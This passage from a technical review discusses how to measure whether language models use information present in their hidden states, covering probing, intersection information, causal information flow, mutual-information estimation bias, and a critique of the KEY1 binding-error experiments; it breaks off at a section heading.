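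Conditional probing trains one probe on a baseline and the hidden state together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference in their scores estimates the usable information that the hidden state adds. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself was fading, while the part that came from context lasted into deeper layers.

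The result still depends on the reader class, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately make no claim about which class is correct. For example, if the baseline is a bit a and the hidden state is a bit b, the two together determine a XOR b, but adding b would not help a linear reader predict it.

For the KEY1 task, the model's own output is a natural baseline. Conditional probing would then estimate how much information about the correct word a linear reader can extract from H beyond what the output provides. This is a limited-reader version of the difference between available and used information. Apart from estimation error, it can't be negative.

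### The rest of the network as the reader

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that researchers should choose a probe to suit a stated research goal. When the claim is that a network failed to use an answer, the relevant reader is the part of the network after the hidden state. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose giving the probe the same architecture as the component that receives the hidden state.

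They applied this to attention heads by training a probe of the same form to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences from BERT's hidden states. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits. But none of the attention weights that BERT's own heads compute closely resembled a syntax tree. Training could give the probe any parameters that an attention head can have, while each of BERT's heads has one fixed set. The method therefore measures what a component could extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract.

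At an early layer, the rest of the network is still a deep transformer. A probe of that size with freely trained weights might decode almost anything, which brings back the problem with the unlimited observer. It would also be hard to know whether training had found the best reader in the class. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes this limitation for large language models used as readers.

At the final layer, the reader is much simpler. The network rescales H (normalisation), multiplies it by the output matrix and picks the highest logit. A linear probe on the normalised vector has the same form, so it is a reasonable choice there. When such a probe beats the output in mutual information, the result shows only that a linear map other than the output matrix would do better on these prompts, though Karim and colleagues describe the model as "provably failing to use available information".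 The result is not very surprising, since they fitted the probe to about 50 words in one type of prompt, while the output matrix has to work for the whole vocabulary and every kind of text.

The result also doesn't show that H contains information that the network never used. In the earlier example where H has two numbers, the output matrix gave weight to the number that encoded apple, but it gave three times as much to the other. H can also contain information that has no effect on the choice. The ranking of 50 candidates depends on at most 49 directions in the normalised vector, because only the differences between their logits matter. If the vector has 2,000 numbers, a probe can use information from at least 1,951 other directions that don't affect the ranking.

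Fitting a second probe to the 50 candidate logits alone would help tell these cases apart. If the second probe did as well as the first, the information had reached the logits and was lost only in picking the highest one. If it did no better than chance, the information the first probe found was probably in directions that do not affect the ranking.

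## Definitions of use based on intervention and behaviour

A limited reader can show what a network could extract from a hidden state. To find out what the network actually extracts, we have to examine how its output depends on that state, and a correlation between the two is not enough.

Suppose the correct answer V is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden state has two features. Feature f₁ always equals V. Feature f₂ equals V 90% of the time, whichever value V has. The network copies f₂ to its output Y, and f₁ has no effect on Y.

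Here f₁ contains 1 bit of information about V and the output contains 0.53 bits, so the routing efficiency is 0.53. The network uses none of the information in f₁, although this efficiency could be misread as meaning that it uses about half. Setting f₁ to 0 or 1 by hand never changes the output, while flipping f₂ always flips it, so all 0.53 bits reach the output through f₂. Even so, f₁ matches the output 90% of the time, because V determines f₁ and usually determines f₂ as well.

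*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines the use of a feature in terms of a specified intervention on the hidden state.

### Intersection information

Neuroscientists face this problem when they record from an animal's brain. Some neurons may respond to a stimulus without contributing to the animal's choice, even when that choice is correct. Panzeri and colleagues proposed in 2017 guessing the stimulus from the neural activity on each trial, then checking whether the animal does better on the trials where the guess is right. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, object that the result depends on the decoder used to guess the stimulus, which may not resemble anything in the brain. They replace this test with what they call intersection information, the part of a neural code's information about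 the stimulus that also informs the choice.

#### Splitting information into parts

Their measure rests on the partial information decomposition. Let V be the stimulus, f the recorded neural activity and Y the animal's choice. The decomposition splits the information that V and f together contain about Y into four parts, none of them negative:

- shared information, which either V or f provides on its own
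- information that only V provides
- information that only f provides, for example about the animal's attention or bias
- synergistic information, which requires both (if Y is the XOR of two independent coin flips, all the information is of this kind)

Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for these four unknowns. I(V;Y) is the shared part plus the part unique to V, I(f;Y) is the shared part plus the part unique to f, and the joint information is the sum of all four. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015) credits Williams and Beer with showing that classical information theory cannot supply the missing quantity. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of one part, and they disagree about which definition to use.

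Williams and Beer define shared information, or redundancy, by taking the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources provide about each value of the target, then averaging over the values. Suppose the target is a record of two independent coin flips and each source shows one of the coins. Each source provides 1 bit about every possible record, so this definition gives 1 bit of shared information. Critics object that the sources share nothing, since they describe different coins.

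Pica and colleagues use a definition by Bertschinger and colleagues that gives 0 bits in this case. It uses the joint distribution in which the sources' information overlaps most, out of all those that keep each source's observed relationship to the target. The dispute has continued, and *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) uses another definition, based on the possibilities that the sources jointly rule out.

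Bertschinger's definition can also find shared information between unrelated variables. Suppose V and f are independent coin flips, with f standing for a fluctuation in attention, and the animal chooses Y = 1 only when both are 1. The definition then gives 0.31 bits of shared information about the choice, although f contains nothing about the stimulus. To exclude such cases, Pica and colleagues compute two redundancies and take the smaller:

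I_II(V;f;Y) = min{SI(Y:{V;f}), SI(V:{f;Y})}.

SI(Y:{V;f}) is the information that V and f share about the choice, and SI(V:{f;Y}) is the information that f and Y share about the stimulus. The second quantity cannot exceed I(V;f), so intersection information is zero in the attention example.

#### What the measure found, and what it misses

In one data set, rats used their whiskers to tell textures apart and were right on about 77% of trials. The errors are useful because they partly separate the choice from the stimulus. The precise timing of the neurons' spikes and their firing rate contained similar amounts of information about the texture (0.0090 and 0.0085 bits), but intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 for rate. Pica and colleagues conclude that the rats' brains read out about 80% of the texture information in spike timing but only about 30% of that in firing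 rate.

These percentages closely resemble routing efficiency, and the two are identical for a model's final hidden state. Since the output depends on V only through H, both redundancies and the intersection information equal I(V;Y). The measure can add to the definition of Karim and colleagues only when a researcher applies it to a part of the network.

Intersection information fails on f₁, however. Because f₁ is an exact copy of V, it shares with the output everything that V does, and its intersection information is 0.53 bits, the same as for f₂. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish neural activity that transmits the information from activity merely correlated with it. In their simulations, intersection information rose when they gave the recorded brain region more weight in the choice relative to a bypass, but it need not fall to zero when that weight does.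 They suggest combining the measure with optogenetics, which switches neurons on or off with light. *MINT*, a more recent toolbox, still computes the measure from the joint probabilities of stimuli, neural activity and choices, so it has the same limitation.

### Mutual information under intervention

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replace observed probabilities with the probabilities that result from an intervention. Here p(b|do(a)) stands for the probability of b after someone sets A to the value a, which cuts A off from its usual causes. The information flow from A to B is

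I(A→B) = Σ p(a) p(b|do(a)) log [ p(b|do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b|do(a′)) ],

where the outer sum runs over a and b, and the inner one over a′. This is the mutual information between A and B in an experiment where a researcher sets A at random, choosing each value as often as it naturally occurs.

The flow from f₁ to the output is 0, which is correct. The flow from f₂ is 1 bit, more than the 0.53 bits the output contains about V, because f₂ controls the output even when it is wrong about V. To follow the information about V, we can measure the flow from V to Y while holding one feature fixed. This flow is still 0.53 bits with f₁ fixed but 0 with f₂ fixed, so the information reaches Y through f₂.

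Ay and Polani also show that observation alone is not enough to answer such questions. Suppose features a and b both copy V, so they always agree. In one network, the output copies a. In another, the output copies a when the features agree and is random when they differ. The features never differ in normal operation, so the two networks produce identical data, and no measure computed from recordings, including intersection information, can tell them apart. But if a researcher sets both features independently, the flow from a to the output with b held fixed is 1 bit in the first network and only 0.31 bits in the second.

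#### Cutting an arrow

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, found cases where information flow misses an influence. In one, feature a is a fair coin flip, feature b copies a, and the output is a XOR b, so it is always 0. If we set b and leave a alone, the output is random whatever value we choose, so the flow from b is zero. If we hold a fixed, b is fixed too, and the flow is again zero. But without the connection from b, the output would not always be 0.

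One way to measure the strength of a connection is to cut it. In a causal graph, where each arrow stands for a direct influence, this means removing the arrow from b to the output and feeding the open end random values drawn from b's distribution. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence from the original joint distribution to the one after the cut. In the XOR example, cutting makes the output 1 half the time, which gives a strength of 1 bit. When an arrow is the only one into its target, its strength equals the mutual information between the two variables it connects.

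Janzing and colleagues compare the cut to distributing a vaccine at random. If elderly people request a vaccine more often and it also works less well for them, age distorts the observed link between vaccination and infection. Random distribution makes getting the vaccine independent of requesting it, while keeping the total number of doses the same.

For the two features, the method gives the arrow from f₁ a strength of 0 and the arrow from f₂ 1 bit. As with information flow, the 1 bit includes the influence of f₂'s errors, so it does not measure how much of the output is due to V. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) warns against reading arrow strength as a contribution and notes that Janzing and colleagues never intended it as one.

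A group of features can also be important when each one has a strength of zero. For example, if the output is the majority vote of three features that all equal V, cutting any single arrow changes nothing because the other two features still agree. Cutting two makes the output wrong a quarter of the time, which gives the pair a strength of 0.42 bits. A researcher who tested the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used none of them.

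These measures are easier to apply to artificial networks than to brains, because a researcher can set any number in a hidden state and rerun the rest of the computation, as in experiments that erase or patch parts of a hidden state. However, an intervention can create combinations of values that never occur naturally. In the example of the two networks with identical data, such combinations account for the whole difference between 1 bit and 0.31 bits. Whether that difference matters for explaining the network's normal outputs is debatable. The choice of measure is not settled either, and *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) later proposed a different version of mutual information for causal flows.

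### Removing the evidence from the prompt

Karim and colleagues intervene on the prompt instead of the hidden state. They remove the evidence for the correct answer, keep everything else, and run the model again. The probability that the model still gives the correct answer is the pseudo-prior. In the KEY1 task, they replace "KEY1 = [apple]" with "KEY1 = [REDACTED]" and leave the filler, the KEY2 line and the question unchanged. If recency bias pulls the model towards banana, the pseudo-prior for apple will be low.

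Unlike the measures based on mutual information, measuring use from a model's behaviour does not require access to the hidden state, so it works for models available only through an online service. It can also be applied to a single prompt if the researcher uses the model's probabilities, whereas mutual information requires a population of prompts.

The comparison should use probabilities and not only the chosen word. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of "apple" from 1% to 40%, but "banana" then has 60%. Greedy decoding outputs "banana", even though the evidence had a large effect.

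The pseudo-prior can't show which part of the hidden state carried the evidence. In the two-feature example, removing the evidence for V would presumably make both features random, and accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%. This drop would show that the output depends on the evidence, but accuracy would fall by the same amount if the network ignored f₂ and copied f₁ with a 10% error of its own.

#### The choice of null

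An edited prompt of this kind is called a null, and there are several ways to make one. Karim and colleagues want it to preserve the template, the question, the candidate answers and, as far as practical, the length. Each method disturbs something:

- **Redacting** the word keeps the line in place but tells the model that someone has withheld a value.
- **Deleting** it shortens the prompt, and may leave empty brackets or a question about a key that the prompt never defines.
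- **Masking** it with a string of the same length keeps the distances the same but introduces symbols that the model would not expect there.

Substituting another candidate, such as cherry, would look natural, but it adds false evidence instead of removing evidence. A model that reads the line correctly would then output cherry, which would be good evidence that the line drives the output. However, the resulting probability of apple would not be a prior.

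A marker such as "[REDACTED]" is a signal to a model trained on ordinary text, because that text includes examples of what usually follows the marker. The model may refuse to answer, or reply that the value is unknown, when it would have guessed if the information were simply missing. Karim and colleagues accept that the marker is not neutral, and describe the pseudo-prior as the model's probability when it is explicitly denied the evidence. They consider this conservative because a lower pseudo-prior raises the amount of information their audits require.

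When measuring use, the marker biases the estimate upward instead. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with the evidence and would guess correctly 2% of the time without it. The KL divergence between these success rates is 3.2 nats. If the marker makes the model refuse so often that its success rate drops to 0.1%, the divergence rises to 5.9 nats. The extra 2.7 nats come from the model's reaction to the marker, not from the word "apple".

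In one synthetic audit with a distance of 2,048 tokens, the choice of null more than doubled the estimated effect of the evidence but did not change the pass-or-fail results. The average probability was 0.84 with the evidence. Without it, the average was 0.18 under the null that gave the lowest value and 0.36 under the null that gave the highest. Taken at face value, these averages give divergences of 1.03 and 0.49 nats, respectively.

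Karim and colleagues respond by running a small family of nulls and requiring a claim to pass under all of them. This protects against an unlucky choice within the family, but it doesn't help if every null in the family leaves a visible gap that the model reacts to.

### Exploitable information

Philosophers ask a related question about when an internal state represents something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system to read them, and that a system can have high mutual information with some variable without any of its states representing that variable. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a system's internal state to represent a feature:

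- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Information is exploitable when the system's behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits what the state is about. A street map meets this condition for someone who can navigate by it, but not for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Yetman leaves the meaning of "can" open, so it is unclear whether f₁ is exploitable. The network's output cannot depend on f₁ with its present weights, but it could after a little retraining. The last condition excludes f₁ either way, since f₁ plays no causal role in the output. In practice, Yetman expects researchers to test exploitability by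 altering the state and checking whether the behaviour changes to match, so this philosophical account also relies on intervention.

The conditions do not require the model to succeed at its task. A person who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and Yetman argues that it would be absurd to say they have no map. Similarly, the earlier model that always outputs the next direction clockwise has a hidden state that represents the correct direction, and changing that state changes the output in a regular way. Yetman uses the map to argue against Harding (2023), who requires that a state be able to misrepresent, on the grounds that misrepresentation explains failure. The clockwise model supports Yetman, because its hidden state is accurate and the error comes from how the later computation uses it.

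Like routing efficiency, intersection information, information flow and arrow strength do not distinguish success from failure. By each of these measures, the clockwise output depends fully on the hidden state. Only the comparison with a pseudo-prior reveals the error. If the model guesses evenly among the four directions when the evidence is missing, the evidence lowers its accuracy from 25% to 0%.

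The table applies each definition to both examples, with the correct answer to each question in brackets.

| Definition | Does the network use f₁? (no) | Does the hidden state drive the clockwise output? (yes) | Is the clockwise output wrong? (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing efficiency, applied to f₁ or H | Wrong: 0.53 | Right | No verdict |
| Intersection information | Wrong: 0.53 bits | Right | No verdict |
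| Causal information flow | Right: 0 bits | Right | No verdict |
| Causal strength of an arrow | Right: 0 bits | Right | No verdict |
| Accuracy compared with the pseudo-prior | No verdict | Right | Right |
| Yetman's four conditions | Right: no causal role | Right | No verdict |

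## Estimating available and used information from samples

To calculate a routing efficiency for a real model, a researcher must estimate I(V;H) and I(V;Y) from a list of trials, each with a correct answer V, a hidden state H and an output Y. The two estimation problems differ because H is a vector of thousands of numbers, while Y is one of about 50 words.

### Lower bounds on available information

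The direct way to estimate mutual information is to divide each variable's range into bins, count how often each combination of bins occurs, and put the frequencies into the formula. If H has 2,000 numbers, even two bins per number give 2²⁰⁰⁰ cells, far more than any experiment could fill. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, note that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

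Variational methods avoid counting. They train a neural network, the critic, to give a high score T(v,h) to real pairs, in which an answer comes with its own hidden state, and a low score to shuffled pairs, in which the hidden state comes from another trial. For any critic,

I(V;H) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln (average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, trains the critic to maximize the right-hand side. The inequality holds for exact averages, but researchers have only sample averages, and a few rare pairs can dominate an average of exponentials.

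Suppose a critic gives a score of 20 to all 800 real pairs in a sample and 0 to all 800 shuffled pairs. The formula then gives 20 nats. But the critic might give a score of 20 to one in every 800 shuffled pairs overall, and a sample of 800 would have at least a one in four chance of containing none of them. If so, the exact value of the bound is only about ln 800, or 6.7 nats. McAllester and Stratos (2018) use this argument against MINE in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. They also found a mistake in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

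InfoNCE, another variational method, uses the critic to match each answer in a batch of K trials to its hidden state. The estimate is ln K plus the average log probability the critic gives the correct match. A log probability is never above zero, so the estimate can't exceed ln K. With batches of 128, Abdelaleem and colleagues saw the estimate level off near 7 bits (4.85 nats). With batches of 32, the limit would be 3.47 nats, which is too low for the KEY1 task even if H identified the word perfectly.

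McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the method's bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with at least 50 samples from any distribution, the bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. The proof relies on the fact that a sample with no repeated values looks much the same whether the variable has a hundred million possible values or infinitely many.

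For 800 trials the limit is 18.4 nats. This is well above the 3.91 nats of entropy in one answer out of 50, so the limit doesn't matter there. It would matter when measuring how much a hidden state reveals about a whole prompt, which can be hundreds of nats.

The KEY1 task also allows a simpler method. McAllester and Stratos suggest computing mutual information as a difference between two entropies, estimating each with a cross-entropy. In general this gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both estimates err upwards and one is subtracted from the other. But if the experimenter draws the answer uniformly from 50 words, the first entropy is exactly ln 50. Subtracting a probe's held-out cross-entropy from ln 50 then gives a lower bound on I(V;H), apart from sampling error, so an ordinary linear probe is already a variational estimator of available information. Pimentel and colleagues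 used the same kind of bound for grammar.

### Bins and added noise

A better estimator of I(V;H) would not help much, because the true value is uninformative. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that it almost always equals H(V) when the prompt determines the answer. Researchers had already found the same problem in simpler networks. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain that if a deterministic network has strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information between its input and a hidden layer is infinite for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs, it equals the entropy of the input for all weights except a set of measure zero, so it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

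Early studies plotted the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden-layer activations over the course of training, and saw it rise and then fall. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) interpreted the fall as a phase in which the network compresses its input. Their network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true value was ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, throughout training. The estimates changed because the researchers had sorted the activations into bins before calculating. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached a flat line at 8.3 nats.

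The estimate depends on the choice of bins. Suppose H is a single number, 0.12 when the answer is apple and 0.27 when it is banana, and the two answers are equally likely. With bins 0.1 wide, the two values fall into different bins and the estimate is 0.693 nats, but with bins 0.5 wide, they share a bin and the estimate for the same network is zero.

The shape of the activation function also affects whether binned estimates show compression. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe and colleagues found that tanh, which flattens out towards −1 and +1, produced a compression phase under simple binning because many activations ended up close to those limits. Linear activation functions did not produce one. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed that whether compression appears can also depend on the binning method. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binned estimates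 measure how tightly hidden states cluster, which may be worth knowing but is a different quantity from mutual information.

Goldfeld and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, which makes nearby states hard to tell apart and the mutual information finite and variable. In the example with 0.12 and 0.27, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves almost all of the 0.693 nats, while noise of 0.075 leaves 0.34. The researcher now has to choose a noise level instead of a bin width. Goldfeld and colleagues defend their choice by training the network with the noise in place. Their digit classifier made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with noise of 0.1, but 2,200 with noise of 0.5. There is no natural noise level to choose for a language model trained without such noise.

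The noisy version also takes many samples to estimate. In one experiment, their theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8. They used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

### What recent benchmarks found

Newer estimators have not removed these difficulties. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) used data with known mutual information to compare estimators based on nearest-neighbour distances, variational estimators such as MINE and InfoNCE, and estimators based on diffusion models. Each type did best in some cases, but all three underestimated mutual information when it was high. Foresti and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the distribution, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information.

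One of their tests resembles reading an answer from a hidden state. They paired images of handwritten digits so that the two images shared only their class, which makes the true mutual information at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At that maximum, MINE was off by 0.40 nats, a related variational estimator called NWJ by 1.36, and a diffusion-based one by 0.51. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the variational estimators failed on raw pixels, but their errors fell to 0.03 nats or less when a trained network first reduced each picture to 16 numbers. One nearest-neighbour method had an error equal to the true value in every condition, as it would if it always returned zero.

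Consistent with this, Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that neural estimators can work when the relationship between two variables depends on only a few underlying dimensions, however many dimensions the variables themselves have. In their synthetic tests, 256 samples were enough for variables with 500 dimensions. They also recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of the data and rejecting it if it keeps changing with subset size.

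The KEY1 task may suit this approach, since 49 probabilities are enough to summarise everything H reveals about the 50 candidates. By the data processing inequality, reducing H to a few numbers before estimating cannot add information about V, so a lower bound on the information that remains is also a lower bound on I(V;H).

### Used information and the half-empty table

Used information looks much easier to estimate if both V and Y take a limited number of values, but whether Y does depends on what counts as the output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity proof from hidden states to the probabilities a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary. If Y were this full list of probabilities, used information would also equal H(V), and nearly every model would have a routing efficiency of 1. Karim and colleagues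 avoid this by defining Y as the single highest-scoring candidate.

The usual method, called the plug-in estimate, is to count how often each answer occurs with each output and treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With 50 answers and 50 possible outputs, there are 2,500 answer-output pairs, so an experiment with 800 trials has an average of 0.32 trials per pair.

Such a table contains apparent patterns even when there are none. If the output has nothing to do with the answer, most of the occupied cells still contain a single trial, so each output seems to go with a handful of particular answers. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the average error for a table with r rows, s columns and n trials as

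(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n,

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. Here that is 49² / 1,600, or 1.50 nats.

Mutual information is H(V) + H(Y) − H(V,Y), so the formula follows from the bias in each entropy estimate. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that a plug-in entropy estimate is too low on average, by about (K − 1)/2n for a variable with K possible values. The pair (V,Y) has 2,500 possible values, so H(V,Y) has by far the largest underestimate, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high on average.

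With so few trials, the terms the formula leaves out are not small. For an unrelated output spread evenly over 50 words, calculating the average plug-in estimate directly, with the cell counts treated as Poisson variables, gives about 1.29 nats. The formula gives 1.50, and the true value is zero.

#### Why subtracting the bias is not enough

The standard Miller–Madow correction subtracts the first-order bias, but it can fail badly when the output is informative. If the model is always right, only 50 of the 2,500 cells can contain a trial, and the plug-in estimate averages 3.88 nats, very close to the true 3.91. Subtracting 1.50 nats would lower the estimate to 2.38.

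*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested several corrections on tables built from neural-network layers. In well-sampled tables, the corrections made little difference. The Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. In poorly sampled tables, it averaged 3.7 bits and lowered some estimates to as little as −3.2 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so those estimates were clearly wrong, but other corrections in the comparison failed without such an obvious sign.

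Another approach is to shuffle the answers among the trials, recalculate the information, and subtract the result as an estimate of the bias. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a neuroscience study that uses this method, notes that the corrected estimate tends to be too low when the true information is high. For the model that is always right, shuffling would remove about 1.3 nats and leave 2.6 nats.

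Neuroscientists usually deal with the problem by collecting more trials per cell. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* sorted its variables into three bins each, which gave at least 9 observations per cell and a median of 22 in its less well-sampled analyses. An average of 9 per cell in the KEY1 table would take 22,500 trials and leave a first-order bias of 0.05 nats.

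### The direction of the bounds

To show that a model has more information available than it uses, a researcher must show that I(V;H) is greater than I(V;Y). This requires a lower bound on I(V;H), which a probe gives, and an upper bound on I(V;Y). Two lower bounds are not enough, because if I(V;H) is at least 2 and I(V;Y) is at least 1, either could be larger.

Accuracy gives no useful upper bound on used information, as the clockwise model showed, even for models that are sometimes right. If a model outputs the correct word for 13 of the 50 answers and permutes the other 37 among themselves (it always outputs plum for apple, cherry for plum, and so on), its accuracy is 0.26 but its used information is the full 3.91 nats. If another model with the same accuracy spreads its errors evenly over the 49 wrong words, its used information is 0.46 nats. Used information can take any value between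 these two at an accuracy of 0.26.

Karim and colleagues show that the used information exactly equals the Fano lower bound plus two slack terms, one for outputs that differ in how often they are wrong and one for errors that favour particular words. In the permutation example, these terms are 0.57 and 2.88 nats. However, measuring them requires estimating probabilities from the same sparse table.

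Methods that make estimation easier also bound the information from only one side. Sorting the outputs into a few groups would fill the table, but grouping can discard information, so the result would be another lower bound on I(V;Y). *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) notes that plug-in estimates tend to err upwards, while variational lower bounds may err downwards. The upward tendency is useful here, but it is only an average and doesn't show how far off the estimate from a single sample might be.

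### The comparison of 0.45 with 2.32 nats

Karim and colleagues support their claim that information is "present but not used" with two measurements of Qwen2.5-3B on the KEY1 task with 256 tokens of filler. The model ranked the correct word first among the candidates on 25.5% of all trials, which gives at least 0.45 nats of used information. On trials where the model output a wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer identified the correct word 73.9% of the time, which gives 2.32 nats by the same formula.

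The 0.45 is a lower bound, and the output could have contained far more information. The true figure would be close to 0.45 if the experimenters drew the competing words at random and the model simply repeated them. This seems likely from the design, but it remains an assumption because the paper does not report the output table.

Karim and colleagues call the 2.32 nats a proxy, since the 50 answers may not be equally common among the errors. If every error occurred on a prompt whose answer was one of two words, H could contain at most 0.693 nats about the answer on those prompts, but the formula would still give 2.32 nats for a probe with 73.9% accuracy.

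The probe was also tested on fewer trials than the full sample of 800. Fitting the probe used half of all trials, and the model output a wrong candidate on about 51% of trials in this condition, which leaves about 205 error trials for the test. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's accuracy is then roughly 68% to 80%, or 2.0 to 2.6 nats by the same formula.

The two numbers come from different populations, and neither is an upper bound on used information. Comparing a probe with the output can still prove a gap, but this requires a lower bound on the probe's information and an upper bound on the output's, both for the same kind of trial. The three other probe conditions have the same weakness, with bounds on used information between 0.00 and 0.04 nats and proxies between 0.13 and 0.87 nats.

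### A protocol that could certify a gap

The probe estimate needs only a small change. The researcher tests the probe on all held-out trials, including those the model got right, and takes a lower confidence limit on its accuracy. Because the answers are evenly distributed over the full set of trials, the Fano formula gives a valid lower bound on I(V;H). Karim and colleagues already tested their probe on correct trials as a sanity check, so they should have the data for this.

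For the output side, we can build an upper limit from the plug-in estimate. H(V) is known to be ln 50, so only H(V|Y) has to be estimated from the table. The plug-in estimate of a conditional entropy is never too high on average, so ln 50 minus this estimate is never too low on average. Chance could still make it too low in a particular sample. But changing one trial out of n can change it by at most (1 + ln n)/n, and McDiarmid's inequality turns that into a margin for error. With 95% confidence,

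I(V;Y) ≤ ln 50 − (plug-in estimate of H(V|Y)) + (1 + ln n) √(ln 20 / 2n).

For 800 trials, the margin is 0.33 nats. The limit requires independent trials but holds for any distribution of errors, so using it would not make the permuting model look uninformative.

The table shows what to expect from a model like the one in the KEY1 experiment. We assume that the model is right 25.5% of the time with its errors spread evenly, so the true used information is 0.45 nats. We also assume that a probe is right on 74% of the held-out trials, which are half of the total. The figures are in nats, and each limit has 95% confidence.

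| Trials | Average plug-in estimate of I(V;Y) | Upper limit on I(V;Y) | Lower limit on I(V;H) | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.62 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 2.26 | 1.4 |
| 22,500 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 2.29 | 1.7 |

With 800 trials the gap is barely detectable, and an unlucky sample would hide it. A few thousand trials would give a clear result. They would take little compute, because these experiments only run existing models on short prompts, and Karim and colleagues evaluated 48,000 prompts in one set of conditions. Using fewer candidate words would also help, because a task with 5 candidates has only 25 cells to fill.

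The researcher also has to choose the layer, the amount of filler and the probe's settings before looking at the test trials. Picking the condition with the largest gap afterwards would make the confidence limits too optimistic.

If the injectivity theorem applies to the model, I(V;H) is 3.91 nats, and the upper limit on I(V;Y) is enough to certify a gap without a probe. In the 800-trial example, the gap would be at least 1.96 nats. A probe is still useful because it shows how much of the information about V in H a linear reader can extract.

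## Decoding studies: correct answers found inside wrong outputs

The probe accuracy of 73.9% comes from experiments in which Karim and colleagues made small language models mix up words from their own prompts. They used the KEY1 task and a second task that assigns three values in turn to a single key (KEY = [alpha], then KEY = [beta], then KEY = [gamma]), with filler after each, and asks for the first value. Both have about 50 candidate words, each a single token. Each stretch of filler was 256 to 2,048 tokens long in the main experiments. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 2 to 3 billion parameters.

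### Gating errors and binding errors

A model can fail these tasks by outputting something other than a candidate word, such as a punctuation mark or the start of a hedging phrase. Karim and colleagues call this a Stage 2A or gating error. If the model outputs the wrong candidate, they call it a Stage 2B or binding error. They tell the two apart by comparing the highest logit among the candidates with the highest logit among all other tokens. If the highest candidate logit is lower, the model has not entered what they call answer mode.

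In the main experiments, most errors were binding errors. They made up 65% of the errors by Qwen2.5-3B on the KEY1 task with 256 tokens of filler, and 98% of those by Llama-3.2-3B with 2,048 tokens. Some of the percentages are based on very few errors. For example, all of Gemma-2-2B's errors on the KEY1 task were binding errors, but the model made only four errors in 800 prompts.

The proportion also depends heavily on the filler. The main experiments used filler that repeated the competing word, but an appendix gives results for Qwen2.5-3B with one neutral token repeated instead:

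| Task | Filler tokens | Gating errors, filler with competing word | Gating errors, one repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEY1 | 256 | 35% | 79% |
| KEY1 | 512 | 2% | 99% |
| KEY1 | 1,024 | 3% | 100% |
| First value | 256 | 19% | 81% |
| First value | 512 | 1% | 100% |
| First value | 1,024 | 5% | 100% |

With the repeated token, nearly all the long-distance errors were failures to give any candidate. A third task has only one key, so no other key competes for the answer, but its filler still repeats a wrong word. With 256 tokens of this filler, 99% of the errors were again gating errors, and the correct word ranked first among the candidates on 91% of prompts. So at these distances, most of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were binding errors only when the prompt contained both a competing assignment and many copies of the competing word.

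An error counts as gating whenever the model outputs none of the candidates, even if the one it ranked highest was also wrong. On the KEY1 task with 1,024 repeated tokens, every error was a gating error, but the correct word ranked first among the candidates on only 25% of prompts. Getting the model to enter answer mode would not have fixed the errors on the other 75%.

### What the probe recovered

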